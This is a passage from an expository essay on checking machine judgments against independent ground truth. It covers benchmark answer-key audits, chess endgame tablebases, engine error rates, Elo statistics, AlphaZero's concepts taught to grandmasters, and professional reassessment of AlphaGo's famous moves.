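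On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models agreed on the same alternative answer. The audit upheld the objection to the answer key in 59 of these cases and rejected it in the other 35, so a consensus of models is a good reason to recheck a key but not enough to replace it. Among the 445 questions that divided the leading models, the audit upheld objections to 60 keys, but only four of those keys were wrong and two outdated. The other 54 questions were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as defensible, so they could not have produced a single winner. The audit relied on models, which may share mistakes with the models under test, and doctors have yet to review the flagged questions.

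### Five tests of a good verdict

A good verdict meets five conditions, though few real verdicts meet them all. It does not depend on either party's opinion, both parties agree beforehand to accept it, it arrives in time, it covers the disputed cases, and the judgment being tested does not alter it.

It can be hard to notice when the ground truth depends on the opinion of one party to the disagreement. When Zhai and colleagues checked Humanity's Last Exam, their reviewers could see how several leading models had answered. Experts had the final say, but if the models' answers swayed them, the corrected key moved closer to the answers of the kind of system it was meant to grade. This could account for some of the models' higher scores.

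If both sides agree on the standard beforehand, the loser can't reject it afterward. Buzzard's criteria were public before Alpöge's proof was, so nobody could have tailored them to it. But a Stanford specialist whose plan the MYCIN panel rejected could reply that the panel merely preferred different drugs.

How quickly a verdict must arrive depends on the decision it informs. A thirty-year forecast will eventually prove right or wrong, but too late for anyone choosing a forecaster today. Developers often replace a language model within months, so the long-term results of its medical advice may become known only after the model is out of use. Researchers can use an earlier sign instead, such as a blood test, if they have evidence that it predicts the result they care about.

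When the ground truth settles only some of the disputes, the result can be the reverse of what settling all of them would show. Suppose that in the worked example it settles only 50 of the 80 disputes, and the machine wins 35 to 15. That looks decisive (z is about 2.8), but if the expert was right in the other 30, the expert leads 45 to 35. The unsettled disputes are rarely a random sample. Zhai and colleagues confined their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they considered correctness easier to establish. A large majority of the humanities and social science questions that had failed their initial check had answers that they could call neither right nor wrong.

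Finally, a judgment can change the result that is supposed to test it. If a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff step in, the patient may stay well and the warning will look mistaken. Similarly, X-ray data lack some of the information needed to compute a map of a protein, and experimenters often take the missing information from a predicted structure. The map can then resemble the prediction even where the prediction is wrong. To guard against this, crystallographers leave the doubtful part of the structure out of the calculation and check whether it still appears in the map.

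## Chess endgame tablebases: settling disputes by complete solution

Chess endings with few pieces come close to meeting all five conditions for a good verdict. A computer works out the results in a tablebase from the rules alone, so no player's opinion affects them. The results cover every position in the ending that experts could disagree about. Players had written about these endings for centuries before computers solved them, so a tablebase can also show which of those writers were right.

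Both sides always have a king, and the kings count as pieces. "Queen against rook" is therefore a four-piece ending.

### Working backward from checkmate

The method is called retrograde analysis. The mathematician Richard Bellman described it for chess in 1965, and in the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used it to solve queen against rook. To find every position that White can win, a program does the following:

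1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the positions in which Black is in checkmate. It also marks those in which a capture has just left a smaller ending that an earlier table shows to be won for White.
3. It marks every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position.
4. It marks every position with Black to move in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
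5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new marks.

The program then does the same for Black's wins. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Steps 3 and 4 differ because White needs only one good move, while Black loses only if every move is bad. Leaving captures aside, let *W*ₙ be the set of positions where White is to move and can win in at most *n* moves. A position belongs to *W*ₙ₊₁ if White has a move that gives checkmate, or a move after which Black has a legal reply and every such reply leads into *W*ₙ. There are finitely many positions, so the set eventually stops growing.

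An expert cannot reasonably dispute the result, because the marks amount to a proof. From a position marked in the tenth round, White has a move that leads to a position marked in an earlier round, whatever Black replies. White can repeat this until checkmate or a winning capture. In an unmarked position, Black always has an answer to White's move that leads to another unmarked position, unless Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. White can avoid losing in the same way. A skeptic can choose any defense to a won position and play it out against the table.

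The program that generates a tablebase could still contain a mistake. Programmers have made a few over the years, so it helps when independent programs produce the same results. Researchers have also used formal proof to confirm that tables for some four-piece endings follow from the laws of chess.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) gives Thompson's own account of queen against rook, an ending with about 1.9 million positions. The computation took half a day on a mainframe and marked over 1.7 million positions as won for the queen, in 31 moves at most. In many of the others, the rook can capture the queen immediately. In a few, the rook can give check forever, because taking it would be stalemate.

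Masters told Friedel and Thompson that winning with a queen against a rook was easy, then failed to do it against the computer's defense. Walter Browne, a former US champion, started from a position winnable in 31 moves and had not won after 45. He studied the ending and won from another position later that month, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. The masters were right that the queen wins, but they had judged how easy it was from games against people, who defend less well than the computer.

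### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defense for a lone knight against two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner, with its king beside it. Kling and Horwitz considered this a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Players later realized that the bishops could drive the knight out, but assumed that the defender could set up the same defense in another corner. For more than a century, endgame manuals continued to list the ending as a draw.

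The British endgame expert John Roycroft questioned this analysis in a 1972 book. Stiller's *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996) reports that most players then considered the ending a draw, but that Roycroft called it "controversial or unknown". Thompson's database settled the question in 1983 by showing that the fortress only delays the two bishops, which generally win, although the win can take 66 moves.

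The old judgment probably lasted because it was hard to test. An analyst who failed to win after forty accurate moves would have concluded there was no win, and opponents and students who had read the same manuals would have agreed. A majority vote of experts would have been wrong, and so would a program trained on their answers.

Roycroft then tested how well a person could play the ending, now that it was known to be won. In an experiment called "Expert Against Oracle", he studied the ending and then played the side with the bishops against the database, which defended perfectly. According to Stiller, people found it quite difficult to understand how to win the endings whose accepted results Thompson had overturned.

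A position is won if a winning method exists, even if no one can carry it out, so a player's failure to win does not show that the table is wrong. An expert can check any line of play against the database and see that the bishops win, yet be unable to explain or reproduce the method. We can therefore have conclusive evidence that a machine is right without understanding why.

### Rook and bishop against two knights

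Stiller extended the method to six pieces, using a computer with 65,536 processors. Most of the endings had about 6.2 billion positions each. The most surprising result was for rook and bishop against two knights. The side with the rook wins 96% of the positions in which it is to move, and the longest win takes 223 moves. Stiller warns that such percentages overstate the chances of winning in normal play, because the side to move in a random position can often capture a piece immediately. He still classes the ending as a general win.

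Most of the standard manuals had disagreed. Roycroft had wrongly written in 1972 that the ending was "known to be a draw", the same year he raised his doubts about the two bishops.

Friedrich Amelung, who edited the chess column of a Riga newspaper, studied the ending from 1902 and correctly concluded that the defense was hopeless. He ran a contest for readers to solve an example, but died in 1909, before he could develop or promote his work. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, later rejected his conclusion in a large study of endings without pawns. Stiller's computation supported Amelung over Euwe, about eighty years after Amelung's death.

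Even the strongest players could make little sense of the winning moves. Albert Silver's *Endgame tablebases* (2018) describes an experiment in which Friedel showed Garry Kasparov's world championship training team two positions from this ending. To get from one to the other, White had to find 28 moves in a row, each the only one that kept the win. The team could not tell which position came first.

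These endings vary in how well experts had judged them before the computer:

| Ending | Experts' earlier judgment | Tablebase result | Longest win, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | Won | Generally won | 31 |
| Rook and bishop against rook | Usually drawn, with some wins of over 50 moves | Usually drawn, with some wins of over 50 moves | 59 |
| Queen against two bishops | Drawn | Generally won | 71 |
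| Two bishops against knight | Mostly considered drawn | Generally won | 66 |
| Rook and bishop against two knights | Mostly considered drawn | Generally won | 223 |

Each length is the number of moves until checkmate or a capture that leaves a simpler won ending. All three reversals involve wins of more than fifty moves, but length does not fully explain the mistakes. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill had already claimed that some wins with rook and bishop against rook took more than fifty moves, and Thompson's analysis confirmed his claim.

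### The fifty-move rule

Under the laws of chess, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rule is meant to stop a player from continuing forever in a position that cannot be won. Ruy López included a version of it in his book of 1561. Players long believed that fifty moves were enough for any win.

After analysts found exceptions to the fifty-move rule, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) began to allow extra moves in certain endings. In 1984 the laws allowed 100 moves in three named endings. Thompson's databases then revealed many more long wins, and in 1989 FIDE lowered the limit to 75 moves and expanded the list to six endings, including two bishops against a knight. That was still too few moves for some of the wins being discovered, including one that takes 223. In 1992 FIDE restored the fifty-move limit for all endings.

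A position can therefore be a win in one table but a draw under tournament rules. Ronald de Man's Syzygy tables, released in 2013, deal with this by using five results instead of three. As Albert Silver explains, these are a win, a win that the fifty-move rule can prevent, a draw, a loss that the rule can prevent, and a loss. In correspondence chess, where players exchange moves over weeks or months, a player can claim a win from a seven-piece table even if it would take more than fifty moves and the same position could be a draw at the board.

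The fifty-move rule affects real games. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmate when Alexander Donchenko claimed a draw. The arbiter counted exactly fifty moves since the last capture or pawn move and granted the draw.

Both tables can be correct even though their results differ, because one covers chess with the rule and the other covers chess without it. Two experts have to agree on which game they are discussing before they can use a table to settle their dispute.

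### Turning tables into rules that people can learn

A table gives the best move in each position but no general advice. Someone who wants to play the ending without a computer has to find a pattern in millions of answers. The grandmaster John Nunn did this in books published in 1992 and 1994, using Thompson's databases.

A player can remember a plan for winning with queen against rook without memorizing 1.7 million positions. Nunn describes a series of defensive positions through which the rook retreats as the opposing queen and king approach. The attacker aims for a position that François-André Philidor published in 1777, in which the defender quickly loses the rook if it is their turn. If it is the attacker's turn, three queen moves bring back the same position with the defender to move.

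Some people can find such a plan themselves. Friedel recalls that Peter Leko, then 14 and later a leading grandmaster, stayed at his house and failed to beat the computer with the queen. Leko worked out a method in bed that night and played it flawlessly the next morning. No one has found a comparable plan for rook and bishop against two knights, so players must consult the table or accept that they will make mistakes.

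### Seven pieces, and some positions with eight

Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces. Bojun Guo and de Man completed the first free set, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. One seven-piece win takes 517 moves to reach a decisive capture or exchange.

There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, about 90 times as many as the 4.2 × 10¹⁴ with seven. In February 2026 the chess server Lichess released a partial eight-piece table that Marc Bourzutschky had computed. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the table covers only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote (reach the far end and become another piece) without a capture. It leaves out the most lopsided of these, in which one side has only a pawn besides its king.

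Limiting the table to positions with a pair of facing pawns makes the computation manageable. Normally, a program must solve every ending that could result from a promotion before it can solve the ending with the pawn. Facing pawns can't pass each other without a capture, and every capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already solved. The table takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes), and its creators sent it from the United States to Europe on three hard drives. It covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, because facing pawns often survive until late in a game.

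The table settles some old arguments. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, Black could draw at move 66 only with one particular bishop move. According to Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the table confirms it. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game from a position that the table shows was won for White.

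Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables any time soon. Thompson told Friedel that storing the results for all 32 pieces would require dismantling a planetary system. For most positions in a game, players therefore have to rely on chess engines' estimates, which can be wrong.

### Checking superhuman engines against the tables

Researchers can use tablebases to measure how often strong engines make mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. They gave it every position, from nine three- and four-piece endings, in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the engine did not have to find the fastest win.

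In queen-against-rook endings, the strong version of Leela's network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions when it chose moves without search. When searching 400 simulated continuations per move, it made 46. In endings with one pawn on each side, search reduced its mistakes from 20,884 to 423 out of 4.7 million positions. In three-piece endings, search eliminated all its mistakes.

The engine rated some of its remaining mistakes highly. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, Leela's network initially rated the drawing move 0.91 and the higher-rated winning move 0.85. The engine still chose the drawing move after searching 1,600 continuations, and switched to a winning move only after about 12,000. Without the tablebase, someone using the shorter search would have had no reason to doubt the engine's choice.

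On its own, the network made mistakes more often in positions whose depth, the number of moves needed to force the result, is rare in the ending. Haque and colleagues did not check how often such positions had appeared in training, but too little training on them is a plausible explanation.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared two leading engines on endings with three to five pieces. With search turned off, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. When Stockfish had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of its mistakes came in positions where it was attacking that pawn, and people seldom miss that capture.

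Neither study shows how often these engines err at full strength. Both allowed far less search than an engine normally uses, and Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish to a rating of 2850. When they added a 400-position search in three endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes. The studies do show that a program built to play at a superhuman level can misjudge a position with only four pieces. A superhuman engine deserves more trust than a human expert when the two disagree, but it cannot replace a tablebase where one exists.

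### When is an ending "generally won"?

Experts usually argue about whether an ending is won or drawn in general, rather than about one position. A tablebase cannot settle such a claim until someone decides what "in general" means. Stiller says that "general win" cannot be defined precisely, but he uses it for endings in which all normal starting positions are won, except some with an obvious problem, such as a piece about to be lost.

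Queen against two bishops and a knight shows how much depends on the definition. Musin (2026), in *Queen vs. Bishop, Bishop and Knight*, reports that older books usually call this ending won for the three pieces. Musin, an amateur analyst, counted every legal position in which the bishops stand on squares of opposite colors and the queen's king is not in check:

| Side to move | Queen wins | Draw | Three pieces win |
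|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 90.75% | 9.09% | 0.15% |
| Three pieces | 21.46% | 39.08% | 39.46% |

Having the move is a large advantage when the pieces stand at random. The queen can often use it to attack two undefended pieces at once, and the three pieces can sometimes use it to take the queen. Musin's conclusion that the ending strongly favors the queen is true of the first row, but if each side has the move half the time, the queen wins 56% of positions, the three pieces win 20% and the rest are drawn.

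Stiller gives different figures again, with the queen winning 85% of positions when it moves first and the three pieces winning 62% when they do. He also counted as wins the impossible positions in which the side to move could capture the enemy king, which probably explains most of the gap between his 62% and Musin's 39%.

The fifty-move rule also favors the three pieces over the queen. In Stiller's tables, the three pieces never need more than 12 moves to win the queen when they can force a win, so the rule does not affect them. The queen may need 63 moves to reach a simpler won ending. Musin's tables do not apply the rule, so some of the queen's wins in the count would be draws in a tournament.

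Players who replied to Musin raised the more basic objection that positions in real games do not arise at random, because the side with three pieces tries to place them so that they protect each other. Another objection was that a person may find it harder to play the queen's side, which has many plausible moves at every turn, than to build a fortress with the three pieces. Accounting for the first objection could change the percentages, but the second is about which side people would win with, whatever the percentages are.

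None of the counts supports the old claim that the three pieces generally win, but none tests it on the positions it was probably meant to cover. For that test, people would have to decide which positions count as normal, because the table can only supply the results. They would also have to count those positions separately for each side to move and apply the fifty-move rule.

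## From won games to verdicts on single moves

Tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, and some with eight, but a chess game starts with 32. For most positions that players argue about, the only independent verdict is therefore the result of a game. That result depends on every move both sides made, so a player can make a bad move and still win. In the sixth game of the 1960 world championship match, Mikhail Tal sacrificed a knight against Mikhail Botvinnik and won, but according to modern engines the sacrifice should have lost.

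Enough games between two players show how much stronger one of them is. If the difference is large, the stronger player's opinion of a disputed move deserves some credit. Researchers can test that opinion by trying each rival move in many games from the same position and comparing the results.

### How much stronger is the winner?

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, converts results into a difference in rating. A player's score *s* is the number of wins plus half the number of draws, divided by the number of games. A player who leads by *D* points has an expected score of

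*s* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

and solving this for *D* gives

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. That is a score of 0.8, which implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 241 Elo points. But a player has almost a one in five chance of winning at least four games out of five against an equal opponent. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's lead runs from about −160 to +920 points, so the five games alone don't rule out that AlphaGo was the weaker player.

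AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 engine champion. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score was 0.5745, which implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 points. *Estimating ELO difference*, a discussion among chess programmers, gives an approximate margin of error (two standard deviations) for *N* games of which a share *d* are draws:

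695 × √(4*s*(1 − *s*) − *d*) / √*N* ≈ 8 points

AlphaZero's lead was therefore between about 44 and 60 points. If AlphaZero had reached the same score without any draws, the margin of error would have been 22 points either way, because results vary more when every game has a winner.

The 52-point lead is much smaller than 241 but far better established. Silver and colleagues also note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* points out that the Elo formula does not treat draws as a separate outcome, but considers the approximation fairly reasonable.

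A rating difference also depends on the conditions of the match. AlphaZero had won an earlier 100-game match against Stockfish with 28 wins and no losses, which implies a lead of about 100 rating points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that some people contested the conditions of that match. In the longer match, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine championship, and each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero's lead was about half as large, although DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches.

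The overall score could still hide weaknesses in particular kinds of position, so DeepMind played further matches from the most popular human openings. AlphaZero won all of them. None of these games was against a person, so the case that AlphaZero is superhuman also relies on the record of earlier engines, which had kept improving since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

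### From a stronger player to a better move

Before testing whether one move is better than another, people have to agree on what "better" means. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, starts from the fact that every chess position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play. A move that turns a win into a draw is a mistake, whoever the opponent is. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best move against a fallible one is the move most likely to provoke a mistake, which depends on the opponent.

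An engine that rates White half a pawn ahead is estimating White's prospects, whereas a tablebase gives the result with perfect play. To test the estimate, researchers can have engines of equal strength play both sides, starting some games after the expert's move and others after the machine's.

Suppose White scores 60% in 400 games after the machine's move and 52% in 400 games after the expert's, with 60% of the games drawn in each set. The difference of eight percentage points is 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 games in each set, the standard error would be almost ten points, and the same difference would be very weak evidence. The games must also differ from one another, because an engine that always gives the same reply would play one game 400 times. For this reason, DeepMind added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves in one match,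 and AlphaZero lost more games as a result.

If the engine that proposed the move also plays the test games, it may miss the best reply when it chooses the move and miss it again when it plays the other side. Using several engines reduces this risk but does not remove it, because they may all miss the same reply. The games also show which move works better for engines, which may not be the better move for a person who cannot find the follow-up.

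### Published analysis that engines overturned

Alexander Alekhine, who became world chess champion in 1927, annotated the games of the 1924 New York tournament in a book. Kingston checked Alekhine's notes with the engine Rybka 3 in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*. About two-thirds of the 110 games needed some comment, although Rybka's analysis supported Alekhine's judgment much more often than not. In one note, Alekhine recommended capturing a rook with a pawn, but this allows a quick checkmate. In another, he called a variation an immediate draw because both sides could keep repeating their moves, but Black can instead advance a pawn and win a piece.

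A reader can check these two corrections without trusting Rybka, because the forced lines are short. Trying every reply shows that the checkmate or the loss of the piece is unavoidable, which amounts to a proof about that position. Other corrections depend on Rybka's estimate of which side is better, and carry only the weight of a strong player's opinion. Kingston left out differences of about half a pawn, and consulted an endgame specialist and a tablebase where engines were less reliable.

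Tal's knight sacrifice was harder to settle. Botvinnik's assistant, Grigory Goldberg, argued that White could have refuted it with a quiet pawn move, 23.a3, followed by a bishop capture. Tal published a defense that he thought led to a draw. Sadler and Giddins (2023), in *Re-Engineering the Chess Classics*, examined the game with modern engines and found mistakes in both analyses. In Goldberg's line, Black can trap the bishop with a simple rook move that all the analysts, including Tal, had missed. But White has a better 25th move. Tal expected a draw after it, but White wins with another quiet pawn move, 26.a4. Goldberg was right that the sacrifice should have lost, but his analysis did not show it.

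The evidence was a set of long variations and games between engines, including one that White won in 63 moves after 26.a4. This is weaker than a forced checkmate, because Black has alternatives along the way that an engine could misjudge. It also supports part of what Tal wrote. He had said that his other moves were bad too, and that if the sacrifice failed, his real mistake was on move 17. The engines rated a knight retreat above the sacrifice, but White still won most of the games they played after the retreat. Tal's sacrifice lost against perfect play, but Botvinnik didn't find the several difficult moves needed to prove it.

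Engines also changed the assessment of an opening choice in the same game. On move 10, Botvinnik blocked the center with a pawn. Players knew of a sharper pawn advance, 10.c5, but did not take it very seriously until Artur Yusupov tried it against Kasparov in 1990. Yusupov lost, although his opening had put Kasparov in difficulty. According to Sadler and Giddins, Black has since done badly in engine tests of the move, notably between Stockfish and Leela. The new assessment depends on these results because no forced line settles it, so stronger engines could revise it.

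### Grading champions with a weaker engine

In *Computers choose* (2006), Guid and Bratko used an engine to grade 14 world champions. In more than 37,000 positions from championship matches, they compared the engine's evaluations of the champion's move and the move the engine considered best. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference, but he tended to reach simple positions, where mistakes are rarer. When Guid and Bratko adjusted for this, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

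The engine was Crafty, whose rating of about 2620 was lower than those of many of the champions it graded. Riis objected that the study measured who played most like Crafty. By this method, Crafty would come first, and stronger engines would tend to score worse the less they resembled it. Riis gave the example of a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001, which Crafty rated more than two pawns worse than its own choice and left out of its top 20 moves.

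In a reply published with Riis's review, Guid and Bratko imagined three players who find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions. A computer that finds it in 70% of positions grades them. Each position also has ten inferior moves, and everyone's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over these. The first player then agrees with the computer in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3%

of positions, and the other two in 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are far too low, but the order is correct.

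This calculation extends the earlier one for a faulty answer key from two possible answers to eleven, and it again assumes that the players' mistakes are independent of the computer's. If they aren't, a player who shares the computer's mistakes could rank above a better player. Riis objected that the champions' agreement with Crafty depended partly on style, so the assumption might fail.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) argued that a stronger engine would be unlikely to reverse the order of players whose scores differed clearly. Guid and Bratko then repeated the analysis with Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of the time, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca still came first and Kramnik second, but Kasparov overtook Anatoly Karpov, and Bobby Fischer did significantly better than before. These changes fit Riis's objection that Crafty undervalued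 moves by both Kasparov and Fischer. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* reports that the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot later ranked players by using Stockfish on a supercomputer to grade 26,000 games. His ranking answers the complaint about the engine's strength, but not the one about style.

Guid and Bratko defended using a weak engine, Crafty, by arguing that small errors cancel out over thousands of positions, which doesn't help when judging a single position. Crafty could rank champions sensibly overall and still be badly wrong about Kasparov's bishop move.

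### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player can accept a stronger engine's move without understanding it, by deferring to the engine's record. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could learn something from AlphaZero and then apply it without its help. They looked for knowledge that people lacked, and gave AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as an example.

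AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights for these numbers, written *v*. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected, and looked for weights that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ stands for the numbers in the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) They preferred solutions with few nonzero weights, to leave out irrelevant information.

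Most of these concepts were of little use, so the researchers kept only those that another program could learn. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also required each concept to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

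Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterward, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
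| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The players had to find the moves in the new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so deference alone cannot explain the improvement. It suggests that the solutions they had studied contained a pattern that people can learn.

But "correct" meant that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. A student can also learn to predict a teacher's mistakes, so the scores alone do not show that the moves were better. That claim depends on AlphaZero's playing strength and on analysis of the positions. A more direct check would have been to play many games from the test positions, some starting with the grandmasters' original moves and others with AlphaZero's.

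Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The sample was small, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested the last explanation. The researchers didn't make such a comparison with the grandmasters, but they did with the student programs, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

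In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move but leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the black pawn had not moved. Players can analyze both versions of the position to see why the detour matters, so they don't have to accept the move on AlphaZero's record alone.

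## How professional Go players reassessed AlphaGo's moves

Between 2015 and 2017, Go professionals watched AlphaGo play moves that their teachers had forbidden, and had to decide whether the program or the teachers were wrong. Unlike the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess moves, they were not given puzzles chosen to teach them. No tablebase exists for a full-size Go board, so they had to rely on game results, their own analysis and, later, stronger programs.

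Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Surrounded points are called territory, which is easiest to make near the edge, and players count lines inward from the edge. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of it for influence, meaning strength toward the center that helps in later fights. In classical theory, according to *The move that taught a machine to dream*, the fifth line is too high for territory and too low for influence. In the corners, players follow standard sequences called joseki, which they have refined over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead.

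### Forecasts before the Lee Sedol match

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, the games did not impress the best professionals. *AlphaGo versus Fan Hui* records that Lee Sedol ranked the program at the top of the amateur level and thought he could give it a head start of one or two stones. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting, two leading Chinese players, put it at the level of a candidate for professional status.

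Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected forecasts for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that March. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved checkers, would have bet on the human. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, had heard more about AlphaGo than most players and gave each side a 50% chance. Lee Sedol wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, admits that he expected an easy victory.

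The professionals had reasons for their low opinion of AlphaGo. Go Magic reports that modern engines find clear mistakes in its play against Fan, and even stretches in which Fan played better. But DeepMind had five more months to train the program before it played Lee, and outsiders could not see how much it had improved. AlphaGo's style may also have misled the professionals. It was designed to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, so it gave up points when a safe move was enough. This would look timid to a professional who counts every lost point as an inaccuracy.

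### Move 37

AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on March 10, 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one to press it toward the edge. Players normally use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line, but AlphaGo used it against one on the fourth. This put its own stone on the fifth line and seemed to give Lee territory along the side for too little in return.

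The commentators first thought move 37 was a misclick. According to a participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, they then said they did not understand the move, then that it was known to be bad, and finally accepted it with surprise. Fan Hui, by then an adviser to DeepMind, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the other black stones. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*) and went on to lose.

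Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. This figure measures only how unusual the move was, and most moves that people almost never play are terrible. Even so, people often quote it as a measure of the move's brilliance.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But AlphaGo might have won without it, so analysis by a stronger engine is better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger open-source program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move. This supports the idea behind the move, but not its exact timing. However, KataGo was inspired by AlphaGo Zero, so its analysis is not fully independent, and no forced line of play proves that the move was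 right.

### Move 78

Lee lost the third game too, and with it the match. In the fourth, on March 13, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly, made several more mistakes and resigned. Lee's wedge, move 78 of the game, became famous as the "hand of God". Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo won the fifth game, for a final score of 4–1.

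Analysis with stronger engines has been less favorable to Lee Sedol's "God move". *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018), a discussion among Go players, cites an analysis by Kim Myungwan, a professional of the highest rank, in which the move fails if Black answers on the point next to the one AlphaGo chose. One participant had Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, play both sides after Lee's move, and Black still won. A single game proves little, but KataGo also keeps a comfortable lead for Black, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). Lee said on television in June 2020 that he thought he had been lucky, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

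Of the match's two famous moves, move 37 holds up fairly well and move 78 does not, although Google estimated that both were equally unlikely. Move 78 was not necessarily a mistake, however. If White was already lost, Lee's best chance was to set a problem that AlphaGo in particular would fail to solve, as move 78 did.

### Sixty wins and the early corner invasion

Ke Jie, ranked first in the world, said after the match that AlphaGo could beat Lee but not him. The match was only five games, which left too wide a margin of error to rule this out.

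Between December 29, 2016 and January 4, 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo played leading professionals online under the name Master. It won all 60 games, including two against Ke. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Master's average chance against these opponents was therefore probably above 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. Most of the games were fast, which favors computers, but the record was still far stronger evidence than the match against Lee.

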